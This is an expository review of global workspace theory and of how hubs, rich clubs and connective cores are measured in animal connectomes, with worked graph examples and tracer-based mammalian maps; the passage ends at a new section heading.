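# Hubs and Connective Cores in Animal Connectomes as Evidence of a Global Workspace

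## What a global workspace is and what wiring it would need

Global workspace theory is a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988. It holds that the brain runs many specialist processes in parallel, most of them unconsciously, and that a mental content becomes conscious when it reaches many of these processes at once. The content reaches them through the global workspace, a store or channel with limited capacity. Its spread from the workspace to the specialist processes is usually called broadcast.

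A broadcast needs connections to travel along, so part of the theory can be examined in a connectome, a map of the connections in a nervous system. A connectome is a graph whose nodes are brain regions or single neurons and whose edges are the connections between them. An edge with a direction is called an arc. Researchers have compiled connectomes for several mammals, the pigeon, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the fruit fly, and have searched them for a small, densely interlinked group of hubs, which are nodes with unusually many connections or an unusually central position. How to interpret such a group depends on what wiring a workspace needs, and supporters of the theory do not all agree on that.

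### Specialists, broadcast and ignition

The phrase "global workspace" comes from artificial intelligence, where, according to *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, it meant a short-lived memory through which many specialised programs could work on a problem together. Baars adopted the design to explain why the stream of consciousness is serial and very narrow even though the nervous system is mostly unconscious, works in parallel and has an enormous capacity.

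The specialist processes work largely in isolation. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (2026), gives the example of whatever process turns sound into recognisable speech when a person hears a familiar language. Broadcast makes a specialist's result available to the others. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene illustrates the difference with a low-fuel light in *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?* (2026), a lecture at the Collège de France. A car's electronics register that the tank is nearly empty, but the information stays in one circuit. A driver who notices the light can use the same information to change route or warn a passenger.

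Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, estimate that the workspace holds one to four unrelated items at a time and that a single broadcast lasts roughly 100 to 200 milliseconds. They suggest that this small capacity may be a biological trade-off for global access, since two broadcasts at once would interfere with each other.

Baars first placed the workspace in the reticular-thalamic activating system, a diffuse network that regulates wakefulness. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, object that this proposal conflates the level of consciousness (awake, drowsy, comatose) with its content (a red rose or a yellow sun). Dehaene and the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux, two of the paper's co-authors, had proposed a more definite candidate in 1998, the global neuronal workspace, made up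 of excitatory neurons with long axons spread over many cortical areas. Most are large pyramidal cells in the second and third of the cortex's six layers, with some in layer five. They are especially dense in prefrontal, parietal, temporal and cingulate cortex. These neurons send signals to the specialist areas and to each other, and receive signals from both.

Dehaene and Changeux's version also explains how a content enters the workspace. A stimulus first sends a wave of activity forward through the sensory areas. If the wave is strong enough and attention favours it, it reaches workspace neurons, which send back signals that amplify activity in the areas driving them, and the loop then sustains itself. One subset of workspace neurons fires together and codes the current content, while inhibition silences the rest. This sudden, self-sustaining and exclusive spread of activity is ignition.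 A weaker stimulus may excite the workspace neurons only briefly, which Dehaene calls failed ignition.

All this concerns what Mashour and colleagues call conscious access, which is the availability of information for report, memory and action. Some philosophers doubt that access is all there is to experience. A wiring map can show at most whether a nervous system has the architecture that access would need, so it cannot settle that dispute.

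### The connective core hypothesis

Dehaene and Changeux describe the workspace in terms of the cells and areas of a primate cortex. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, recalls in *Brain Dynamics and Connectivity* that he found their work compelling but largely confined to the human brain. He wanted an account that would apply to any species, including birds. In his book *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010), he therefore first describes the workspace in terms of connectivity and dynamics, without any biology, and then looks for that pattern in real brains.

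Shanahan's *The Brain’s Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition* (2012) gives the fullest statement of the idea for animals. It starts from a problem about cognition rather than consciousness, which is how an animal brings everything it knows to bear on a new situation. Shanahan's main example is Betty, a New Caledonian crow who needed to get a bucket out of a tube. She could not reach it and had only a straight piece of wire, which she bent into a hook. On Shanahan's analysis, she combined two kinds of expertise for the first time, bending pliable materials and using tools to retrieve food, although nothing in front of her showed that they were relevant to each other.

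Searching the possible combinations one at a time would be hopeless, because twenty specialist processes already allow more than a million groupings of two or more. Ordinary parallel processing doesn't help either. It suits tasks that divide into small independent pieces, such as detecting edges across the visual field, and finding a new use for a wire doesn't divide that way. Shanahan calls a group of brain processes that act together a coalition, and asks how one can form when no circuit for it exists in advance. He adds that one coalition has to win outright, if only briefly, because an animal has one body and cannot move left and right at the same time.

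Shanahan's answer is the connective core, a small set of hubs that are central to the whole network and richly connected to each other. Information and influence can flow into the core from all parts of the network and spread back out. He gives the core three roles, each of which addresses part of the coalition problem.

The core broadcasts signals to the processes that might be relevant. The sight of the wire excites the crow's visual areas, which influence the core, and the core spreads that influence through the forebrain, directly to many regions and within a few steps to many more. Processes associated with pushing, pecking or prodding then become active. No central controller selects them, because each process responds or not depending on its own specialism.

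The core lets any two processes influence each other without a direct connection between them. Connecting every pair of *n* specialists with an arc in each direction takes *n*(*n* − 1) arcs. If each specialist instead has one arc into a shared core and one arc out of it, the total is 2*n*. For 100 specialists, that is 200 arcs instead of 9,900. The core needs fewer arcs for any *n* above three, and the difference grows with *n*. The core's own wiring adds little to the total. If it has ten members, with arcs both ways between all of them, it adds 90 arcs and brings the total to 290. A one-way ring would need only 100 arcs, but a signal might have to pass through 98 other specialists to reach its target, whereas paths through the core are short.

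This saving causes congestion, which gives the core its third role, as an arena for competition. Every coalition needs the same channel, which has limited bandwidth. Shanahan supposes that the coalition which comes to drive activity in the core shuts out its rivals by denying them the means to communicate, whereas a telephone network shares its lines fairly among callers. The winning coalition lasts for a moment, then breaks up and is replaced by another. A parallel system thereby produces a series of single states, which chains of mental operations require.

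Shanahan regards a connective core as a prerequisite for sophisticated animal cognition, but not a guarantee of it. He also allows that cores may first have evolved because connections take up space and energy. If the need to save space and energy can produce a core on its own, we would expect brains to have cores whether or not they broadcast anything, so a core in a wiring diagram would not by itself show that the brain has a workspace.

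### Why cabling can count as evidence

Inferring a brain's function from its wiring requires a premise about how brains use their wiring, and Shanahan supplies one by contrasting the brain with the internet. On the internet, software splits a message into packets that may travel by different routes, so we can learn very little from the cables about how information flows through them. A brain region, however, can directly influence another only if it has a direct connection to that region. Shanahan concludes that the pattern of physical connections is good evidence of how information and influence flow around a brain.

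A connectome without a convergent and divergent core would be a serious difficulty for the global workspace hypothesis, while a connectome with one gives it more modest support. This is because a missing connection rules out direct influence, but an existing one shows only that influence is possible, not how strong it is or when it operates. The core's role as a medium of coupling is also in tension with the contrast between the brain and the internet. Shanahan describes the core as able to route influence between any two processes, and Mashour and colleagues call the neuronal workspace a distributed "router". If traffic passes through a shared exchange, the brain starts to resemble the internet in the respect that matters for the contrast. The map shows that a visual area can reach a motor area through the core, but not whether the two are in contact at a given moment or which rivals they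 have excluded.

### Four structural conditions

Shanahan's definition yields four conditions that one can check on a wiring map of any species.

1. Wide input. Connections run into the core from many parts of the network and from many kinds of specialist. Without them a content could arise in some region and have no way into the workspace.
2. Wide output. Connections run from the core back to many parts of the network. These are the lines that would carry the broadcast.
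3. Two-way links within the core. Members of the core have dense connections with each other, in both directions, so that they can settle on a common state.
4. Small size. The core is a small fraction of the nodes. If half the network belonged to it, nothing would be funnelling in or fanning out.

Wide input and wide output need separate checks because a region can have one without the other. Zacks and Jablonka (2023), in *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, describe nuclei in the brainstem that release dopamine or serotonin over wide areas of the brain. This wide output does not show that specialists of every kind can send these nuclei content to pass on. A motor centre, by contrast, can have many inputs but a narrow output to the muscles. A map that records connections without their direction therefore cannot show whether a highly connected hub has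 wide input, wide output or both.

Requiring links in both directions goes slightly beyond Shanahan's wording, which mentions only rich connections among the hubs. But the role he gives the hubs implies this requirement, since members of the core could hardly compete or settle together if influence ran one way. The requirement also matches the neuronal version of the theory, in which tight bidirectional connectivity between the areas creates the conditions for ignition, according to Mashour and colleagues.

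Shanahan sets no numerical threshold for any of these conditions, such as how few nodes make a small set or how many links make a rich one. He also notes that different authors use slightly different criteria for a hub. Researchers therefore need statistics to judge whether a given core is denser or more central than expected, and the answer depends on the comparison network.

The theory also requires competition between contents, limited capacity, and ignition, but these are properties of activity, which a wiring map does not record. The same wiring can support ignition, a sudden and self-sustaining burst of activity, or a signal that fades, depending on the strength of the connections, the balance of excitation and inhibition, and the threshold at which neurons fire. Capacity is the number of contents held at once, not the number of nodes, so a core of fifty regions might in principle hold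 fewer contents at once than a core of ten.

Some of the dynamics can also occur without a connective core. In 2010 Shanahan published a computer model of coupled oscillators whose connections formed a modular small-world network, with dense local clusters and short paths between them. Temporary coalitions formed and broke up much as the theory predicts, but Shanahan points out that the network had no connective core. The model therefore shows that a series of coalitions is not by itself a sign of a core. It is not a counterexample to the hypothesis, because it did not include broadcast through hubs.

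### Strict and liberal readings

How much the four conditions can establish depends on how closely the definition of a workspace follows human brain anatomy. On a strict reading, a workspace is a network of long-range pyramidal cells centred on prefrontal and parietal cortex, so a core located elsewhere and made of other cells does not count. On a liberal reading, any tissue with the right functional pattern counts.

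The anatomical detail behind the strict reading comes from the group around Dehaene and Changeux. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* (Changeux, Goulas and Hilgetag, 2020) equates the workspace with the densely linked core of association areas in the mammalian connectome, and the periphery of the network with the sensory and motor territories. This precision has an empirical basis. The experiments that support the theory compare perceived with unperceived stimuli, mostly in people who can report what they saw. The difference is largely additional activity in prefrontal and parietal cortex, where the long-range cells are also densest.

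None of these researchers, however, treats the anatomy as a definition. Mashour and colleagues deny that conscious access is confined to the prefrontal cortex, and they list the anterior temporal cortex, the cingulate cortex and the precuneus as hubs that may be equally important. Dehaene holds that the basic mechanisms of conscious access are similar in humans and other animals, and that machines could in principle implement them. The fully strict reading is thus less a position anyone defends than a result of staying close to the human evidence. The philosopher Jonathan Birch describes a still more restrained position in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2020). On this "cautious" interpretation, the theory covers only healthy adult humans who can report their experiences and implies nothing about any other case. He contrasts it with an "ambitious" interpretation, on which a global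 broadcast mechanism is evidence of consciousness wherever it occurs.

The liberal reading appeals mainly to people who study other animals. Zacks and Jablonka argue that if minimal consciousness is much older than mammals, and if the theory is a general one, then animals without a neocortex must have something that does the same job. They propose three diagnostic features of a workspace in vertebrates:

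- a network with central hubs that have connections to all the major categories of specialist;
- distinctive dynamics, with a fast forward sweep, slower feedback and ignition;
- a bottleneck that limits how much information the system can represent at any moment.

Zacks and Jablonka's candidate for the workspace in fish is the counterpart of the mammalian hippocampus. It receives visual, auditory and olfactory signals, signals from the lateral line (the organ with which fish sense water movement), and input from regions that assign value. It is also a major source of the output that eventually reaches motor areas. They infer from this that in early vertebrates one structure served both as the memory for events and as the workspace, and that the two functions separated later. Their evidence for the hubs is anatomical and fairly direct. They infer the bottleneck from the arrangement of inputs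 and outputs. They predict ignition from the similarity of the circuits, but know of no one who has looked for it in fish or amphibians.

Birds provide a second reason to define the workspace by its wiring. Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, observe that the region of the crow brain whose activity tracks the bird's report of a faint stimulus lacks the layered structure of cortex. They take the theory's main prerequisite to be a core connected to smaller local modules, which makes layers and cell types secondary. Shanahan also defines the core only in terms of graphs, although his 2012 hypothesis places it in the telencephalon, the front part of the vertebrate brain, which taken literally would exclude insects and worms. In a later commentary on the case for insect consciousness, he set out to reconcile that case with the central claims of global workspace theory.

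In later work that fits neither camp well, Baars and colleagues argue that a conscious content can arise in any region of the cortex and thalamus. The broadcast of a visual scene, for example, may start in visual cortex. They describe the workspace as a functional hub, a capacity for binding and spreading signals that no single anatomical hub contains. Shanahan's core has several members, so the argument against a single hub doesn't rule it out. But if Baars and colleagues are right, the condition that the core be small may be a mistake, because the relevant structure would be the two-way wiring of the whole cortico-thalamic system.

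On a strict reading, the theory rules out the pigeon, the fly and the worm whatever their wiring, because none of them has the required cortex, and the only open question is where the core lies in mammals. A liberal reading allows all of them to be tested, but it may make the test too easy to pass. A human broadcast reaches systems for speech, planning and reasoning about other minds. Building on the philosopher Peter Carruthers, Birch asks how many of these could be removed and still leave a workspace of the relevant kind. If any broadcast network qualifies, very simple robots will turn out to be conscious, but requiring the full human set would be arbitrary. In *Non‐human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021), Henry Shevlin calls the general difficulty of applying human-derived theories to other systems the specificity problem.

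In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, Carruthers argues that broadcasting is all-or-nothing in humans, but that across species the systems receiving the broadcast resemble ours only to varying degrees. He concludes that if the workspace theory is correct and fully reductive, there is no further fact to discover about which animals are conscious. In *Global Workspace Theory and Animal Consciousness*, Birch (2020) replies that Carruthers dismisses too early the possibility that many animals definitely share a core broadcast mechanism. Comparative connectomics can provide anatomical evidence about that possibility.

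Zacks and Jablonka's first feature helps keep the liberal reading from being too lax as a wiring test. Their major categories are perception, motor control, memory and value. They drop attention, the fifth category in the original neuronal model, arguing that competition within the networks can serve the same function. Wide input and output then means connections spread across these kinds of system, so a hub with hundreds of connections to visual areas alone would not qualify.

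## How hubs, cores and rich clubs are measured

Shanahan defines a connective core using words such as "central" and "richly connected". Network scientists quantify these properties with several statistics, which do not always identify the same nodes.

These measures can all be worked out by hand for a network of twelve nodes. Nine nodes form three modules of three, and every node in a module has an edge to the other two. The remaining three nodes are hubs. Each hub has an edge to both of the other hubs and to every node of one module. The network has 21 edges: nine within modules, three between hubs, and nine between hubs and modules. For now, each edge counts as a two-way connection.

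### Degree, betweenness and modules

The degree of a node *i*, written *k*ᵢ, is its number of edges. In the example, a module node has degree 3 and a hub has degree 5. The degrees add up to 42, twice the number of edges, because every edge has two ends. When edges have weights, such as counts of nerve fibres, researchers often add up the weights instead and call the total the node's strength.

Betweenness centrality measures a node's position. For a node *h* it is

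*BC*(*h*) = Σ *g*(*h*)/*g*,

where the sum runs over all pairs of other nodes, *g* is the number of shortest paths between the two, and *g*(*h*) is the number of those paths that pass through *h*. Each hub in the example lies between the three nodes of its own module and the eight nodes elsewhere, so it scores 3 × 8 = 24, out of 55 pairs of other nodes. The module nodes score zero. The measure assumes that signals take the shortest path. A brain has no routing table to keep them on it, so betweenness is at best an estimate of traffic.

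A module, or community, is a group of nodes with more edges among themselves than chance predicts. A common way to find modules is to search for the division of the network with the highest modularity,

*Q* = Σ [*L*/*m* − (*D*/2*m*)²],

where the sum runs over the modules, *L* is the number of edges inside a module, *D* is the total degree of its nodes and *m* is the number of edges in the whole network. In the example *Q* is 0.52 if each hub belongs to the module it serves, and 0.31 if the three hubs form a fourth module. The search would therefore settle on three groups of four.

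Once the modules are fixed, the participation coefficient measures how evenly a node spreads its edges over them:

*P* = 1 − Σ [*k*ᵢ(*c*)/*k*ᵢ]²,

where *k*ᵢ(*c*) is the number of edges from node *i* to module *c*. A node whose edges all go to one module scores 0. A hub in the example has three edges within its group and one to each of the other two groups, so *P* = 1 − (9 + 1 + 1)/25 = 0.56. *Frequency-specific network topologies in the resting human brain* gives the cut-offs that Guimerà and Amaral introduced. A hub with *P* up to 0.30 is a provincial hub, which mainly serves its own module. A hub with *P* between 0.30 and 0.75 is a connector hub, and anything higher is "kinless". The hubs in the example are connectors.

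The score depends on how the analyst divides the network into modules. If the three hubs are treated as a fourth module, their *P* falls to 0.48 and that of the module nodes rises from 0 to 0.44, although no edge has changed.

The cut-off for calling a node a hub is also a convention, and a stricter one would give fewer hubs in the same connectome. *Topological organization of connectivity strength in the rat connectome* gives a region one point for each of five measures on which it ranks in the top third (in-degree, out-degree, betweenness, participation and shortness of paths) and calls it a hub if it has at least four points.

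### K-cores, rich clubs and knotty centres

A hub is a single node, whereas a core is a group of nodes, and three measures are used to find such groups. The simplest is the *k*-core, the largest part of the network in which every node has at least *k* edges to other nodes of that part. To find it, one removes every node with fewer than *k* edges and repeats this on the remaining network until no such nodes are left. The whole example network is a 3-core. Raising *k* to 4 removes the nine module nodes first, which leaves each hub with two edges, so the hubs are removed next and the 4-core is empty. The *k*-core therefore doesn't separate hubs from modules here, but the order of removal does. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* (Shanahan, Bingman and colleagues, 2013) uses this order to divide each *k*-core into "sub-shells", with the nodes removed last in the innermost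 one.

The rich-club coefficient is the density of connections among the nodes of high degree:

*φ*(*k*) = 2*E*/[*N*(*N* − 1)],

where *N* is the number of nodes with degree above *k*, and *E* is the number of edges among them. For *k* = 3 only the hubs qualify. They have all three of their possible edges, so the coefficient is 1. For the whole network it is 42/132, or 0.32.

That rise from 0.32 to 1 is little evidence of a rich club by itself. Colizza, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting rich-club ordering in complex networks*, showed that the coefficient increases with *k* even in completely random graphs, because nodes with many edges are more likely to share one. They therefore divide the coefficient by its value in a null model, a randomised network with the same degrees. A normalised rich-club coefficient above 1 indicates a rich club.

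A simple estimate of the chance that two nodes share an edge is *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/2*m*. Each hub has five of the 42 edge ends, so the estimate for a pair of hubs is 5 × 5/42, about 0.60, and the normalised coefficient is about 1.7. For very large hubs, the estimate can exceed 1. Two nodes of degree 10 in a network of 40 edges have an estimate of 1.25, although they can share only one edge. For this reason researchers usually generate hundreds of randomised networks and take the average.

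*Rich Club Organization of Macaque Cerebral Cortex* sorts edges into rich-club connections between hubs, feeder connections between hubs and other nodes, and local connections among the other nodes. The example has three rich-club, nine feeder and nine local connections. The rich-club coefficient uses only the three rich-club connections, so it is evidence about whether the core is densely connected internally, but not about whether the core has wide input and output, which depend on the feeder connections.

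A core may also be central without having nodes of high degree. Shanahan and Wildie (2012), in *Knotty-Centrality*, describe a network in which several modules connect only through one central module. All traffic between the outer modules must cross it, but its nodes have no more edges than any others, so neither the rich-club coefficient nor the *k*-core finds it. Their alternative scores a set of nodes *S* by multiplying its internal density by its share of the network's betweenness:

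*KC*(*S*) = *E*/[*N*(*N* − 1)] × Σ *bc*(*i*).

Here *N* is the number of nodes in *S*, *E* is the number of arcs among them, and *bc*(*i*) is node *i*'s betweenness divided by the total for the network. The set with the highest score is the knotty centre. The three hubs in the example have all six possible arcs among them and all of the network's betweenness, so they score 1, the maximum.

In a map of the power grid of the western United States, Shanahan and Wildie found a knotty centre of four nodes with only four to seven edges each, none of which belonged to the grid's rich club of 26. The algorithm may miss the best set, because *n* nodes have 2*ⁿ* subsets and checking them all is impossible beyond small networks. The measure also doesn't require the set to be small, and in one human map the knotty centre included over 40% of the regions. Shanahan and Wildie therefore added a "compact"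 version that favours sets that leave out more of the network.

### What direction changes

Now suppose that each of the nine feeder edges carries signals only from the module to the hub, while the hubs still influence each other in both directions, as do the nodes within each module. The undirected map of the network does not change, so it has the same degrees, betweenness and rich club. But content that starts in one module can now reach only the three hubs and not the other modules. The core receives signals from the modules but sends none back, so it cannot broadcast.

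| Score for the hubs | All edges two-way | Feeders inward only |
|---|---|---|
| Undirected degree | 5 | 5 |
| Undirected rich-club coefficient | 1 | 1 |
| In-degree | 5 | 5 |
| Out-degree | 5 | 2 |
| Directed participation coefficient | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Knotty-centrality of the three hubs | 1 | 1 |
| Directed betweenness of each hub | 48 | 6 |
| Module nodes that a hub can reach | 9 | 0 |

The loss may not show up even in a directed measure. The directed participation coefficient that Shanahan and colleagues use averages the spread of incoming and outgoing arcs, and a hub's two remaining outgoing arcs go to two different groups, so the score hardly changes. Knotty-centrality stays at 1 because it uses each hub's share of total betweenness, and the hubs still have all of it even though the total fell from 144 to 18.

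Out-degree does reveal the change. With the feeders pointing inward, a hub has two outgoing arcs and a module node has three, so a rich-club analysis no longer puts the hubs at the top if it ranks nodes by out-degree, though it still does if it ranks them by in-degree. If the feeders all pointed outward, the results would be reversed, and the core could broadcast to the modules but receive nothing from them. A test for a workspace therefore needs separate rankings by in-degree and out-degree. It also needs a null model that preserves both for each node, like the one in *Rich Club Organization of Macaque Cerebral Cortex*.

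### Choosing a null model

Whether a network has a rich club can depend on what the null model holds fixed. The loosest null model keeps only the number of nodes and edges. Under this model, any three nodes in the example have an expected density of 21/66, or 0.32. The hubs' density is 1, which is 3.1 times that, but much of the excess arises only because hubs have more edges.

The most widely used null also keeps every node's degree. Milisav, Bazinet and colleagues (2024) explain the usual procedure, which Maslov and Sneppen introduced, in *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks*. The computer picks two edges at random, say A–B and C–D, and swaps their ends to make A–D and C–B. After many swaps, the pattern of connections is random, but every node has as many edges as before. The example's ratio of 1.7 uses this null.

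A spatial null accounts for the greater likelihood of connections between nearby regions. *Signal propagation via cortical hierarchies* sorts edges into bins by length and swaps them only within a bin, which keeps the degrees and roughly keeps the lengths. Suppose the three modules in the example lie far apart, with each hub beside its own module. The hub-hub edges are then the only long ones. If every new edge must match the length of the one it replaces, no permitted swap can alter them. The null therefore has the same three hub-hub edges, so the ratio is 1 and the measure no longer detects a rich club.

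It also vanishes if the null keeps both the degrees and the number of edges inside each module. Each group of four in the example already has all six possible edges, so the null must have them too. This uses up all three edges of every module node. Each hub has two edges left, which can only go to the other hubs.

Rubinov (2016), in *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes*, found this effect in maps of the mouse and fly brains. Random networks that kept each area's strength and the total weight inside each module reproduced the density of every reported rich club to within about 5%. Rubinov concludes that rich clubs are "spandrels", by-products of having modules and hubs together. The term comes from architecture, where a spandrel is the roughly triangular space left over when an arch is set in a rectangular frame.

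The argument weakens the claim that evolution selected rich clubs for their own sake, but a rich club that arose as a by-product can still carry signals, and Rubinov allows that evolution may have put it to a new use. However, the combination of hubs and modules, like the need to save space and energy, could give a brain a dense core whether or not it broadcasts anything, so finding one is weaker evidence for a workspace. Zamora-López, Chen and colleagues (2016) regard hubs as plausible integrators, but add in *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* that identifying modules and a rich club does not explain how a brain integrates information.

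A null model can also hide a rich club by reproducing it. In 2004 Zhou and Mondragón reported a rich club in the Internet, but Colizza and colleagues found none after normalising the coefficient. Muscoloni and Cannistraci (2017), in *Rich-clubness test*, attribute this to the swapping procedure. In the upper half of the degree range, the real Internet and its randomised versions both had every possible edge between hubs, so the ratio could not rise above 1. Muscoloni and Cannistraci devised a null model that preferentially breaks links between hubs, and the Internet's rich club was significant against it (*p* < 0.001). Because they designed this null to have a low rich-club coefficient, exceeding it is a weaker result than exceeding a typical network with the same degrees.

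A null that holds more features fixed can make a rich club easier to find. Milisav and colleagues tested human MRI networks for a weighted rich club, in which the connections between hubs are unusually strong. In one of their two datasets, the club was significant only against a null that closely preserved each region's strength as well as its degree. They suggest that ordinary swapping gives hubs more strength than they really have, because many real connections between hubs are long and weak. The real connections are then compared with an inflated baseline, which makes a rich club harder to detect.

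### Significance, effect and membership

A *p*-value depends on both network size and effect size. In the example, each pair of hubs has an estimated 0.60 probability of sharing an edge in a random network with the same degrees. If the pairs were independent, all three edges would appear in about one in five such networks. The ratio of 1.7 is therefore a large effect but far from statistically significant.

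In a big network, by contrast, even a small excess of edges between hubs can be highly significant. Suppose there are 1,000 hubs, and the null predicts an edge between 10% of their 499,500 pairs, or 49,950 edges. If the pairs were independent, the total would typically vary by about 210 edges in either direction. An excess of only 2%, or about 1,000 edges, would be more than four standard deviations above the null's prediction. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) analysed a much larger network in *Network statistics of the whole-brain connectome of Drosophila*, a map of the fruit fly's brain with about 128,000 neurons.

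The definition of a rich club doesn't limit its size. Any degree at which the normalised coefficient exceeds 1 can serve as the club's threshold, and a lower threshold includes more nodes. Lin and colleagues report a rich club containing about 30% of the fly's neurons. This club is only a few per cent denser than the degree-matched null. A club that large fits poorly with the condition that a workspace core be small.

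Testing each degree separately can produce odd results. When Muscoloni and Cannistraci did this for a network of yeast proteins, the coefficient was significant only at a few low degrees, where the "rich" nodes included many poorly connected ones. They propose a single test for the whole network, which finds no rich club in the yeast network. It finds the degree at which the real coefficient exceeds the null average by the most, then compares that difference with the largest differences in 1,000 random networks. They subtract the null value instead of dividing by it because a ratio exaggerates differences between small densities. A density of 0.02 against an expected 0.01 gives a ratio of 2 but a difference of 0.01, while the hubs in the example have a lower ratio, 1.7, but a larger difference, 0.40.

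The coefficient averages over all pairs of hubs, so it can also hide a split between groups of hubs. Six hubs that form two separate triangles have six of their 15 possible edges, a density of 0.40. If the null model predicts 0.20, the ratio is 2, even though no edge joins the triangles. *Rich-club vs rich-multipolarization phenomena in weighted networks* (2008) reports such local groups of hubs and recommends inspecting the hubs' subgraph as well as the average. Two separate groups of hubs would be a poor candidate for a single workspace.

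### Degree, module size and the diverse club

All the rich-club results above start from degree or strength, but a node can have a high degree just because it belongs to a large module. Suppose we add a fourth module to the example, with ten nodes all linked to each other and a single edge from one of them to one of the hubs. The new nodes have degrees of 9 or 10, well above those of the hubs. Their normalised rich-club coefficient is about 1.6, so they form a rich club by the usual criterion. They are also the network's innermost *k*-core. But nine of the ten have no edges outside the module, and no path between the original modules passes through any of them.

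In *Evidence for hubs in human functional brain networks*, Power, Schlaggar and colleagues (2013) argue that earlier studies that ranked brain regions by degree may have found parts of large brain systems instead of critical hubs. The problem is worst in functional networks, where an edge means that the activity of two regions is correlated. Regions in the same system tend to be active together, so each has an edge to most of the others whether or not an axon connects them. Wiring maps reduce the problem because an edge requires a physical connection, but a region in a large, densely wired module will still have a high degree.

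Bertolero, Yeo and D'Esposito (2017), in *The diverse club*, propose ranking nodes by participation coefficient instead of strength. They compare the top fifth of nodes by participation coefficient, the diverse club, with the top fifth by strength, the rich club. They used functional networks from humans and the roundworm, wiring maps of the roundworm and the macaque, the US power grid and the world's air routes. In each, the diverse club was typically at least as densely interlinked as the rich club, relative to a null model. They then deleted 50% to 90% of the edges within one club or the other. In every network, deleting edges within the diverse club lengthened the paths between nodes more.

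Bertolero and colleagues conclude that the diverse club is the true integrative core. Their evidence that it differs from the rich club is strongest for human functional networks, where no more than 23% of nodes were in both clubs. In the structural networks the overlap ranged from 18% to 63%, so in some of them the two clubs shared most of their nodes. The two clubs also did not differ consistently in average betweenness.

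The core of a workspace should connect to many kinds of specialist, and the participation coefficient measures this better than degree does. But it ignores how many connections a node has. A thirteenth node in the original example, with only one edge to each of the three modules, would have a *P* of 0.67 and outrank the hubs. The score also depends on how the network is divided into modules, and Bertolero and colleagues repeated their analysis with nine different methods of finding them. Defining the club as the top fifth of nodes fixes its size in advance, so the result cannot show that a brain's core is small.

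## Cat, macaque and rodent brains mapped with tracers

Researchers need a map that shows the direction of each connection to check a core's input and output separately. For mammals, such maps come from tract tracing. A researcher injects a small amount of tracer, a dye or other marker, into one region of an animal's brain. Neurons take up the tracer and carry it along their axons, the long fibres that reach other cells. The researcher later examines slices of the brain to see where the tracer went.

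An anterograde tracer travels from cell bodies to the ends of their axons, so it shows where the injected region sends its output. A retrograde tracer travels from axon endings in the injected region back to their cell bodies, so it shows where the region's input comes from. Researchers can also count the cell bodies that a retrograde tracer labels and use the counts to give each connection a weight. If an injection in region B labels 10,000 neurons outside B, and 50 of them lie in region A, the connection from A to B has a weight of 0.005.

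A single retrograde injection shows which regions project to the injected region, but not where that region projects. If an injection in region B shows that region A projects to B, finding out whether B also projects to A requires another injection, in A. With retrograde tracers alone, testing whether a region has both wide input and wide output therefore requires injections all over the brain.

### Cores in the collated maps

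The first large maps pooled published experiments from many laboratories. The map of the cat's cortex has 53 areas in one hemisphere and 826 connections, 30% of the number possible. Its areas fall into four modules: visual, auditory, somatosensory-motor and frontolimbic. Eleven hubs, spread across all four modules, have more connections with each other than they would in random networks that keep each area's number of connections. The hubs lie far apart on the cortex but are more densely interconnected than the areas within any module. Paths between areas that serve different senses mostly run through the hubs, while the primary visual cortex lies on no shortest path between other areas.

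The case for the cat's core is about combining the senses, not about a global workspace. Its three criteria are that integrating areas have access to information from the whole network, that they have enough connections with each other to share it, and that removing them makes the modules more independent. The first corresponds to wide input and the second to links within the core, but none requires the hubs to send information back to the rest of the network.

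Modha (2010) announced a long-distance wiring diagram of the macaque brain, compiled with Raghavendra Singh, in *Breaking News*. Logan Harriger, Martijn van den Heuvel and Olaf Sporns analysed its cortical part in *Rich Club Organization of Macaque Cerebral Cortex*. The data come from 410 tracing studies and cover 242 regions with 4,090 connections, only 7% of those possible. Harriger and colleagues found 14 nested rich clubs, with between 12 and 45 members. The densest has 12 members in prefrontal, cingulate, parietal and temporal cortex, with at least one in each of the network's five modules. These members have 64% of the possible connections between them. When the researchers added the thalamus and other deep structures, the innermost club was still entirely cortical. Only one subcortical region, the mediodorsal nucleus of the thalamus, joined any of the larger clubs.

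At least one member of the 12-member club lies on 58% of the shortest paths between regions outside it, compared with 50% in random networks with the same degrees. Most of the club's centrality therefore follows from how many connections its members have. The club's internal connections stand out more, since 12% of these paths use one, compared with 6.5% in the random networks.

The directions of the connections suggest some division of labour. In a larger club of 34 regions, four frontal regions receive at least 25% more paths than they send out, while the entorhinal cortex and parts of the insula and cingulate cortex show the opposite imbalance. Signals may therefore tend to cross the core in one direction. This is compatible with broadcast as long as the regions that mainly receive can reach those that mainly send. Harriger and colleagues say only that the rich club is "reminiscent of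 proposals of an integrative core or 'workspace'".

In *Topological organization of connectivity strength in the rat connectome*, van den Heuvel, Lianne Scholtens and Marcel de Reus analysed 67 cortical and subcortical regions in one hemisphere of the rat brain, linked by 1,397 connections. They identified 14 hubs, including medial frontal areas, the insula, the entorhinal and perirhinal cortex, and part of the amygdala. They write that such hubs may be the anatomical substrate of "a neural 'global workspace'", and call the rat's rich club an ideal candidate for a central backbone of integration.

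In the rat map, hubs have about 84% of the possible connections among themselves, and 94% of those are two-way. Much of that 94% is expected, because at that density about 84% of connections would be two-way by chance. Even so, van den Heuvel and colleagues found significantly more two-way connections than in random networks.

In the mouse, some evidence comes from modelling how activity would spread from the sensory areas. *Multisensory integration in the mouse cortical connectome using a network diffusion model* combines the routes from all the senses and finds an hourglass pattern, in which many routes converge on a few core nodes. The claustrum, a thin sheet of grey matter beneath the cortex that Francis Crick had earlier proposed as a possible gateway to consciousness, is one of the crucial nodes for combining the senses. Researchers have also reported rich clubs in mouse wiring, although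 Rubinov considers them by-products.

### Untested connections and dense networks

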